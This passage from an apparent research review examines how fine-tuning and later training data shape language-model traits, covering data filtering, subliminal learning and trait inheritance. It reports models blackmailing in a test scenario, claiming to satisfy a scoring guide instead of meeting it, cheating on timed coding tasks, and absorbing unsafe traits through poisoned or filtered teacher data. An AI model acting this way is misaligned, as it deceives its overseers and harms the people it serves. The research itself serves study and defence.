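The best-supported method so far combines explanations with examples. Anthropic's advice data consists of examples that contain explanations, and 3 million tokens of it had a larger effect than hundreds of millions of tokens of the company's documents. Documents are also not necessary for broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas they trained on.

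A better test would train four versions of one base model, with documents, with advice, with both and with neither. Each version would then undergo reinforcement learning that rewards either harmless behaviour or cheating, in separate runs. If the documents helped only when harmless behaviour was rewarded, the behaviour rewarded in later training would be the likely explanation. If adding documents to good advice helped in neither case, developers could probably do without them.

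## Can filtering the data remove an unwanted trait?

A developer can try to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the training examples that caused it and training the model again. To find those examples, the developer uses data attribution, which scores each example by its estimated contribution to a given behaviour, and deletes the ones with the highest scores. In 2026 two groups tried this on ordinary SFT data, and it worked much less well than they had expected.

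### Scoring 25,000 examples

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee used LoRA to fine-tune the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, roughly 1% of Dolci Think SFT. They picked seven behaviours that set the fine-tuned model apart from the midtrained one. The fine-tuned model used more bold text, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned liberal, gave answers friendlier to the Chinese government, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

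They scored every training example with four kinds of method. The simplest used a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate how strongly each example might encourage the behaviour, on a scale from −5 to 5.

The second method was a probe. Olmo 3 32B wrote some responses that showed the behaviour strongly and others that showed the reverse, and the probe learned to tell their activations apart. The score of an example $x$ is

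$$s_{\text{probe}}(x)=\hat w^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the average activation on the example, $\mu$ is the average over the training set, and $\hat w$ is the direction that separates the two kinds of response, scaled to length 1.

The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations of the two versions, and let $q_1,\dots,q_K$ be questions that bring out the behaviour. Then

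$$v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_1(q_k)-h_0(q_k)\big),\qquad s_{\text{act}}(x)=\frac{v^{\top}\big(h_1(x)-h_0(x)\big)}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

An example scores highly if fine-tuning moved the activations on it in the same direction as on those questions.

The last method, EKFAC, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced the model's behaviour on a set of target questions. It resembles the gradient comparison that He and colleagues used to find seemingly harmless data that poses a risk, but it also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

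Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples for each behaviour and retrained. For all seven behaviours except refusal, this generally did no better than removing 10% at random. Removing 25% did not help much more. Filtering with the probe did appear to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that model also resembled the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so the training had probably failed to turn it into an assistant.

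Removing 10% of the examples did not change how often the retrained model used the phrase "your feelings are valid". This is odd because only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a cut fifty times that size could have removed them all.

In the one case tested, using the judge's scores to remove more and more of the examples that present both sides of a question reduced the behaviour, but removing examples at random reduced it just as fast.

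Bold text is easy to find, so they also tried stripping the bold markers from the training examples instead of deleting the examples. The share of answers containing bold text did not fall. This result is in some doubt because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported in the comments that removing bold did help when it covered the right documents and not only the coding data. The same reader found bold text in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. Different test questions might explain the gap, but if the higher figure is right, SFT contributed much less to the habit than the original experiment suggested.

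### A control where the source was known

To test whether the scoring methods work, Rosser and Lee built a dataset whose bad examples they could identify with certainty. It contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary chats. They removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and asked the eight standard questions.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Bad examples removed | Bad share of what was left |
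|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% | 0 | 50% |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 50% |
| EKFAC | 12.15% | 4,249 | 29% |
| Activation method | 6.14% | 4,058 | 32% |
| Probe | 2.65% | 4,583 | 24% |
| Judge model | 0.00% | 5,837 | 3% |
| True labels | 0.00% | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and the probe found enough that filtering them out removed most of the misalignment. EKFAC did poorly, although it used the most computing time of any method in the paper that tested it. It removed more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so it must matter which bad examples remain.

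The control shows that the methods can trace a trait to its source, but it was an easier test than the main experiment. It removed half of the dataset instead of a tenth or a quarter, and the bad examples all came from one source with one theme. The standard questions can also miss conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues still found it when only 5% of the data was bad, a smaller share than the 24% the probe left.

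Another problem is that the judge's instructions were the same for every behaviour, apart from the description of the behaviour. The judge had to ignore an example's topic and look for habits such as deference, hedging and uncritical agreement. Those are plausible signs of a misaligned or evasive assistant, but they have little to do with bold text. A judge that succeeds on bad financial advice may therefore still miss the source of a formatting habit.

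### Training on code alone

A different experiment helps explain why filtering failed. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model on only coding problems in one run and only reasoning and science problems in another. These datasets contain hardly anything about politics or feelings. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

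Refusal therefore behaves like something a model learns from specific examples. It falls when those examples are removed and stays low when they were never included. When the two researchers combined the coding problems with the quarter of the data that scored highest for refusal, refusals came back. These results agree with the Tülu 3 ablation that left out the safety data.

The other behaviours seem to have been in the model before SFT. The midtrained model could answer as an assistant, but it often failed to stay coherent. Starting its reasoning with "Okay, " was enough to make it behave more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours this removed the difference entirely. In another test, the pair took answers from the fully trained Olmo 3, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and let the midtrained model continue. They concluded that most of the behaviours predated SFT,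 and that SFT had taught only refusal and validating feelings.

The persona account can explain this. If a model has already learned an assistant character, including its formatting and politics, it may need only a little training to adopt that character, and any assistant data can provide it. Olmo 3's midtraining data also included Tülu 3, the mixture from which its SFT data was derived, so deleting an example from the SFT data can leave a related example in the midtraining data.

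To see how much of the effect came from midtraining, Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment on the model from before that stage. They had to train it four times as long to get a coherent assistant, which then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially at reducing the validation of feelings. But the models that scored lower on a behaviour were often worse assistants too, so part of the improvement may come from general damage to the model.

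Filtering didn't remove the validation of feelings from the midtrained model, which remains puzzling because SFT apparently taught this behaviour, like refusal. The post's other explanation is that SFT does teach such behaviours, through faint signals spread over nearly all the data. A commenter combined the two explanations, suggesting that the features which select a persona may be spread across the text in ways no reader would recognize. A co-author of the post was less sure, and suspected that in a similar case, a dataset that covertly promotes Catholicism, an expert could find a slight slant in every document.

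The experiment's small scale could affect its results. Only 49% of its model's answers counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think SFT model and 14.5% for the midtrained one. A model only partly trained as an assistant may mostly be learning to act as one, which would favour the persona explanation. Full training, which updates all the parameters on 2.3 million examples, might teach more traits directly, and those could be easier to filter. With 100 questions per behaviour, a small advantage of filtering over random removal would also be hard to detect.

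### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) started from a similar disappointment with Gemini. The team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT:

- **Negative emotion.** A user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarizes documents dated 2026, and the judge counts how often it doubts that the year really is 2026. There are 800 such prompts.
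- **Blackmail.** The test is a modified version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

Olmo 3 doesn't show these traits, so the team could look for where the two training pipelines diverge. It took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses. One was the original set, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each generated one of the others. The team then fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set. All four sets used the same prompts, so any difference between the resulting models must come from the responses.

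Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but largely disappeared when the student was trained on the original Olmo responses. Students trained on responses from Kimi and GLM also tended to behave like their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's SFT prompts replaced Gemini's own, and then hardly depended on the teacher.

Olmo 3's good score on blackmail probably reflects a lack of ability, because it almost never identifies the opportunity to blackmail anyone. This doesn't fully explain the improvement in Gemini 3 Flash after training on Olmo 3's responses. That version identified the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, and when it did, it was the least likely to use it.

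The team next mixed the two sets of responses. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts (7% of the data) where either response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 prompts (5%) where either response involved role-play. Using Gemini's responses on those prompts and Olmo's on the rest produced the trait, and the reverse mix removed it. But deleting those prompts and keeping Gemini's responses on the rest had almost no effect on the trait.

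### Why deletion is weaker

Deleting an example only takes away its own push towards the trait. Replacing it also adds a push the other way. A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the log-odds that the model shows date confusion are a sum of two parts, $D$ from the date prompts and $R$ from all the others. Gemini's responses contribute $+D$ and $+R$, Olmo's contribute $-D$ and $-R$, and deleted prompts contribute nothing. With $D=4$ and $R=3$, the probability of the trait is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is the total:

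| Date prompts | Other prompts | Total $L$ | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 7 | 99.9% |
| Deleted | Gemini | 3 | 95% |
| Olmo | Gemini | −1 | 27% |
| Gemini | Olmo | 1 | 73% |
| Deleted | Olmo | −3 | 5% |
| Olmo | Olmo | −7 | 0.1% |

The same pattern appears whenever $D>R>0$, meaning that the date prompts contribute more to the trait than the rest of the data combined, but the rest still contributes something. Google DeepMind describes the second condition as leakage, in which related behaviour makes up for the deleted examples. When the team chose prompts at random and gradually increased Gemini's share of the responses, date confusion rose smoothly, as one would expect if many examples each contribute a little.

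It took fewer Gemini responses to affect blackmail, and nearly every subset the team tried did so. One subset was just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix that either model had refused. Gemini's responses to these prompts increased blackmail even though they made up less than 1% of the mixture. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that many kinds of response could convey this tendency.

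This also explains why data attribution does badly here. Most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce a trait, removing a few examples has no effect, so these methods don't identify any example as a cause.

### Subliminal learning

Training responses can carry a hidden signal that passes on a trait even after filtering. According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers. The researchers filter out anything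 that refers to the trait and train a student model on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training.

In the original experiments this worked reliably only if teacher and student shared an initialization, meaning that both started from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still states the finding with that condition. A theorem cited in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) gives a reason for it. Suppose both models start at parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small step $\varepsilon\Delta$ that lowers some loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, such as the loss for loving owls, so that $\Delta=-\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the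 student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters move by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The teacher's loss, measured on the student, changes by about

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_0)^{\top}\,\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta=-\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0.$$

The argument holds for prompts on any topic, because a squared length is never negative. So imitating the teacher on lists of numbers can't make the student like owls less, and will usually make it like them more. If the student has a different starting point, its $J$ is also different and the argument no longer applies.

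Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and that the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait doesn't carry over between different models. They also found subliminal learning only when they trained with LoRA, not when they trained the whole model.

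Google DeepMind argues that its results can't be subliminal learning in this sense, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initializations, yet two of the traits passed between them. The students also didn't simply copy their teachers, since they showed less date confusion and more blackmail. One could add that the date prompts mattered most for date confusion, which suggests that the content of the responses carried the trait, whereas in the owl experiment the content is irrelevant. The need for a shared initialization also counts against subliminal learning in Olmo 3, since models from other families wrote most of the responses it was trained on.

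### Inheritance between unrelated models

Later work has made the shared starting point look less essential. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a Qwen model that it was Claude, GPT or one of three other models. The Qwen model then wrote data on unrelated topics, and the team removed every model name from it. A Gemma model trained on this data ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases. This took 20,000 examples for one identity, 50,000 for two and 100,000 for the other two. Google DeepMind used only 10,000 examples, so its argument is stronger against the strict form of subliminal learning than against faint signals in general.

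More data also strengthened a harmful trait when teacher and student were the same model. Dong and colleagues gave the teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on the numbers it wrote. The students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who tests a small sample of a large dataset could easily miss such a trait.

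Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to how developers use a teacher. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly. Nothing in the resulting data concerned safety. The table shows how often students trained on each teacher's answers avoided harm in a later test.

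| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A third student, Ministral 8B, showed the same order. Teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker and less regular effect, and tests of refusal showed no consistent effect, so a student doesn't always inherit its teacher's traits.

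Part of the signal is in small word choices. At about 2% of positions in the responses, the two teachers would have produced different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those tokens out of the loss, the gap between the two students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens made little difference. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect, so paraphrasing isn't a reliable way to clean a dataset.

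Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified teacher's did work for the Qwen2.5 student, which then avoided harm 47.4% of the time, about as often as when all the answers were replaced. The Granite student needed three quarters of them replaced. Scores on the questions themselves barely changed. The Gemini experiments led to the same conclusion, though here the replacements could be chosen at random.

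Records of agents at work can also carry a trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes students that picked up unsafe behaviour from a teacher's filtered records. The visible actions in those records were, if anything, milder than the ordinary model's, but the style was very different. The teacher's plans were about 9–14 words long, compared with 65 for the ordinary model, and a classifier that only counted words could tell the two sets apart perfectly. A filter for dangerous actions would not detect this difference.

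### The other explanations

Changing the responses made a large difference to blackmail and date confusion, so pretraining alone did not determine those traits. Pretraining may still play a part in negative emotion, because Gemini 3 Flash expressed more of it than Olmo did after training on identical data.

The prompts could also leave the behaviour underspecified. For example, there may be no training example in which a user repeatedly insists that the model is wrong, and deleting more examples can't fill that gap. Anthropic blames a similar gap for Claude's blackmail. This could reasonably explain negative emotion, but Google DeepMind couldn't distinguish it from the possibility that Gemini's own SFT prompts sometimes led the teacher to give frustrated responses. Neither explanation accounts for blackmail or date confusion, which changed while the prompts stayed the same.

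A more ordinary explanation is that the filter misses mild examples. A response that shows slight confusion about a recent date may pass a filter for date confusion and still teach a little of it. Many such examples would explain why the trait remains after deletion, and a better filter would fix the problem. But in Rosser and Lee's longer experiment, filtering with the judge was no better than random removal at any stage, and the behaviours also appeared after training on code. Coding problems are unlikely to contain many mildly liberal answers, so the persona account explains that result more easily.

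This explanation has two versions. A model might recognize from a few clues that it is Gemini and adopt everything it read about Gemini in pretraining. Such an all-at-once change is unlikely, because the three traits responded so differently to the same changes. Or the model might infer its character from the SFT data as a whole. Google DeepMind regards the smooth effect of mixing as mild evidence for this second version, but does not decide between it and the explanation based on mild examples.

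These findings are also informal and come from a post labeled a research update. They cover one student model and a few traits, and the team guessed which groups of prompts to test. The team still doesn't know which individual responses carry the traits. Replacement also needs a second teacher that lacks the trait and is good enough at everything else, which a frontier developer may not have.

### Where filtering does work

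Filtering has worked better when identifiable examples teach the behaviour directly. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples from datasets with bad examples mixed in substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Training only on the worst 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. Even there, simple methods that compare activations sometimes failed on unfamiliar data such as grade-school mathematics.

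The strongest counterexample comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, which studies a fault that OLMo 2 7B acquired in preference training without anyone planting it. Before this training, the model refused a request to write false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses differed in the same direction.

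| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the better and worse responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, a smaller share than Rosser and Lee removed with little effect. But the top-ranked pairs here clearly demonstrated the unwanted trait. In each of the top five, the "better" response fulfilled an offensive or explicit request and the "worse" one declined. The trait was also a reduced tendency to refuse, and refusal was the only behaviour that filtering could change in Olmo 3.

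Swapping the labels worked better than deleting the pairs, just as replacing responses worked better than deleting prompts in Gemini, although swapping slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics. Removing all the data from particular source models worked best, and it is easier than judging examples one by one if the developer has recorded which model wrote each example. Scoring the data with the probe cost about $30 once Goodfire had built it, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a judge model. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining cost more than scoring.

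For broad traits, filtering may be less dependable than other interventions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes adding traits to Llama 3.1 8B through slightly poisoned data and then trying to suppress them. Removing the offending tokens suppressed broad traits less reliably than inoculation prompting, steering during training or changing the reward.

Filtering can also remove knowledge, if it happens early enough. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. After further training on 300 million tokens of specialist papers, these models still did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than models trained on the unfiltered data. A model can hardly learn the details of a laboratory method from unrelated text, but it can apparently pick up an assistant's manner from almost anything an assistant writes.

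## Do the effects of fine-tuning data survive later training?

Most of the experiments described so far tested models straight after SFT. Developers usually go on to preference training and reinforcement learning, which could erase, preserve or strengthen the effects of the SFT data. If later training erased them, the choice of SFT data would hardly matter for the model people use.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

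Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT-only versions, which the team made by fine-tuning the two pretrained models on Gemini's own SFT mixture.

Some tests presented an ethical dilemma in a single prompt. A judge model counted how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being tested. Other tests measured over-refusal and unsafe responses. In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit, and the judge counted attempts to cheat. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized user prompts and looked for unwanted behaviours, though many of the cases it flagged were probably false alarms.

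The SFT-only and production versions had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests, which surprised the team. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but warned against generalising to other model families and noted that future versions of Gemini might differ.

The comparison can't show how much of the behaviour comes from SFT and how much from pretraining, because it has no version without SFT. One reader suggested that Gemini's safety training in the reinforcement learning stage may be weak, in which case a developer with stronger training would see a larger change. Reinforcement learning could also affect the SFT-only versions indirectly. If a model that had already been through reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT responses, training on them could pass on what that model had learned.

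### How a model acquires opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed smaller models through training and reached a similar conclusion about their values. They defined a model's value on a topic $T$ as the average probability that its answers take each stance:

$$v_\theta(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s\mid x,y,T)\big],\qquad s\in\{\text{support},\text{neutral},\text{oppose}\}.$$

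Here $X_T$ is a set of questions on the topic, $y$ is the model's answer to question $x$, and $s$ is the stance. The researchers used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, based on prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points during training, the model answered each question five times and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

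The team fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, separately on WildChat and Alpaca. Developers use both datasets to teach general instruction following, but the models also learned each dataset's typical stance. On the topics tested, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

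The team then trained these models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the model, and its training signal fades once the better response is ahead by a set margin.

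Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. Their figures support this better for DPO than for the other methods. With UltraFeedback, DPO changed stances by at most 0.13 on the three topics they list. SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change, which is more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

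### Why most preference data changes values so little

The team's explanation is that the better and worse responses in these datasets usually express similar values. They differ mainly in length, tone and style. The way DPO works shows why this matters. For a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\lambda\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

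where $\beta$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model learns to prefer $y^+$. Suppose both responses support immigration. The first term makes supportive answers more likely, the second makes them less likely, and the two effects roughly cancel. The model mostly learns the difference in style.

To test the explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supportive response as better in one version of the dataset and the opposing response in the other. The table shows how much preference training changed the probability of a supportive answer about immigration.

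| Method | UltraFeedback | Synthetic pairs, supportive response better |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The explanation fits DPO, which barely changed the model's stance with ordinary pairs but changed it greatly with synthetic pairs whose responses disagreed. It doesn't fit PPO or SimPO, whose effects were no larger with the synthetic pairs.

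The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty on drift, and found that a weaker penalty allowed more change. They attribute SimPO's small effect to its margin, but changing the margin made little difference, which is odd if the margin stops the model from changing further.

SFT still limited what DPO could do. When responses opposing immigration were labelled as better, DPO moved the model towards opposition but did not make it the model's main stance. The SFT model had rarely opposed immigration, so DPO had to make an unlikely kind of answer common instead of strengthening one the model already gave.

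### When later stages changed safety

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 report safety scores after each stage of training, and some of these scores changed considerably between stages. The two papers use different test settings, so the scores are best compared within each row.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
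| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8, then 83.6 after a longer run |

Most of the loss of safety behaviour in the two smaller Tülu 3 models came from DPO, even though Lambert and colleagues included safety prompts in that stage. About 15% of their pool of preference prompts came from the three safety datasets used in SFT, slightly more than those datasets' share of the SFT mixture. So repeating the safety prompts was not enough to preserve the behaviour.

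The fall in Tülu 3 may have occurred because the judge model that compared responses sometimes preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. Goodfire found pairs with this preference in the data for OLMo 2, which came from a similar process, but nobody has shown that such pairs caused the fall in Tülu 3.

DPO also reversed a loss from SFT. Tülu 3 had low TruthfulQA scores after SFT, but DPO raised them to 56.1 at 8 billion parameters and 67.9 at 70 billion, well above those of its predecessor. A developer who judged the SFT mixture only by the scores right after SFT would have worried about a problem that DPO then fixed.

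The final stage of Tülu 3 rewarded only correct mathematics and precise instruction following. It changed the safety scores by less than two points in either direction.

The results for *Olmo 3* show that a training stage without a dedicated safety dataset can still have a large effect on safety. DPO, which used pairs contrasting a response from a strong reasoning model with one from a much weaker model, raised safety by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points in safety over the first 750 steps and another 14.8 when the developers extended the same run to 2,300 steps.

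The developers' summary of the longer run lists gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, but not this one. The judge model that scored chat responses may have contributed by giving careful answers higher scores. Better reasoning may also have helped the model recognize harmful requests. The developers had removed the usual penalty on drift, so training could move the model far from its starting point.

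The longer run also erased the model's AlpacaEval gain from DPO. The model scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after 2,300.

### What decides whether an effect lasts?

An effect of SFT is more likely to last if the later training doesn't reward or penalize it. It may even grow, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows with a simple model. Suppose a model chooses action $i$ with probability $\pi_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. Reinforcement learning then changes each parameter at the rate

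$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for the action and $\bar r$ is the current average reward.

Suppose a model can solve a task politely or rudely, and either solution earns a reward of 1, while failure earns 0. If the model starts out polite 20% of the time, rude 10% of the time and unsuccessful 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.3. The parameter for the polite solution then grows at a rate of $0.2\times(1-0.3)=0.14$, and the one for the rude solution at $0.1\times(1-0.3)=0.07$. The polite solution pulls further ahead and eventually dominates, even though both earn the same reward. The same mathematics applies to motives. If an honest motive and a selfish one lead to the same rewarded actions in training, the one that starts out more common will tend to dominate, and the difference may show only in new situations.

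When bad behavior earns more reward, a good starting point may only delay it. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can always get the reward by cheating. If honest solutions are much more common at the start, the model learns those first, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. *Physics of RL*, which uses another toy model, adds that more varied training tasks can make a model pursue reward for its own sake even if it rarely did so at the start. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

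Some evidence suggests that the effects of fine-tuning data survive later training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on responses that a teacher model had written to satisfy a scoring guide. During reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model increasingly claimed to have met the guide's requirements instead of meeting them. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses. The rate was 1.7% for a second model prepared with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on text the model writes itself. The first model's habit probably came from the SFT data, and the judge had been rewarding it. When the judge was told to give no credit for such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

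Differences between SFT datasets can also stay hidden until reinforcement learning begins. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares a narrow and a varied SFT dataset for training agents that work in a computer's command line. Models trained on the two datasets performed about equally well after SFT, but after reinforcement learning, the one trained on varied data was much better. Varied SFT data also reduced reward hacking, which in these experiments mostly meant ending the task early.

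Effects seem to last better in situations close to the original training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that later training weakened this effect without removing it. When OpenAI tried similar documents on a larger model, the benefit on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents survived reinforcement learning, but the benefit on more realistic tests faded, and the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more there. Both studies added documents before SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about SFT data.

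Later training that targets a behaviour can also change it well beyond the training examples, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found when they rewarded beneficial conduct. Anthropic's better-aligned models remained better aligned than the others throughout reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

Another round of SFT may erase more of the effects of earlier fine-tuning than reinforcement learning does. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is much more robust. This is consistent with models losing refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. SFT may be more destructive than reinforcement learning partly because it trains a model on text it might never have generated, whereas reinforcement learning usually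 uses the model's own responses.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model such reversals mathematically. They divide the change in alignment during fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its distribution of responses is. A narrower distribution makes the reversal stronger. If that holds for refusals, a model trained on thousands of nearly identical refusals might lose them more easily than a model trained on varied refusals, but this has not been tested yet.

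### Where should developers spend their effort?

Gemini's SFT-only and production models score similarly, which suggests that later training stages don't reliably remove faults such as the date confusion and blackmail that Google DeepMind traced to SFT responses. Improving the SFT data therefore seems worthwhile for Gemini.

Other developers would first have to make the same comparison for their own models. It requires only the pretrained model, the SFT mixture and the tests they already run on the finished model. If the scores change a lot after SFT, as they did for Tülu 3, improving the refusal data may be wasted effort if the developer hasn't checked the preference data first.

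One useful check is to compare how often a trait appears in the preferred and rejected responses. If refusals of harmful requests are more common among the rejected responses, DPO will counteract the SFT data, however many safety prompts the mixture contains. If they are equally common in both, DPO will probably leave the behaviour roughly as it was after SFT.

Before a long reinforcement learning run, a developer can try a short run from each candidate SFT mixture, because mixtures that look equal after SFT may lead to different behavior later. But if cheating earns more reward than honest work, better SFT data may only delay the cheating, and the developer also has to fix the reward. It is still unknown how much a good starting point protects a model in a full-scale run. Geodesic, which is trying to build such starting points from midtraining and SFT data, says that the field has not yet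 seriously tested this.

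## How are datasets chosen, and how is the choice tested?

A developer can test only a small fraction of the possible dataset mixtures. With 17 datasets, each contributing any multiple of 5% of the total, there are more than seven billion combinations. Most developers therefore choose by trial and judgement, although several formal methods now exist.

### Choosing by trial

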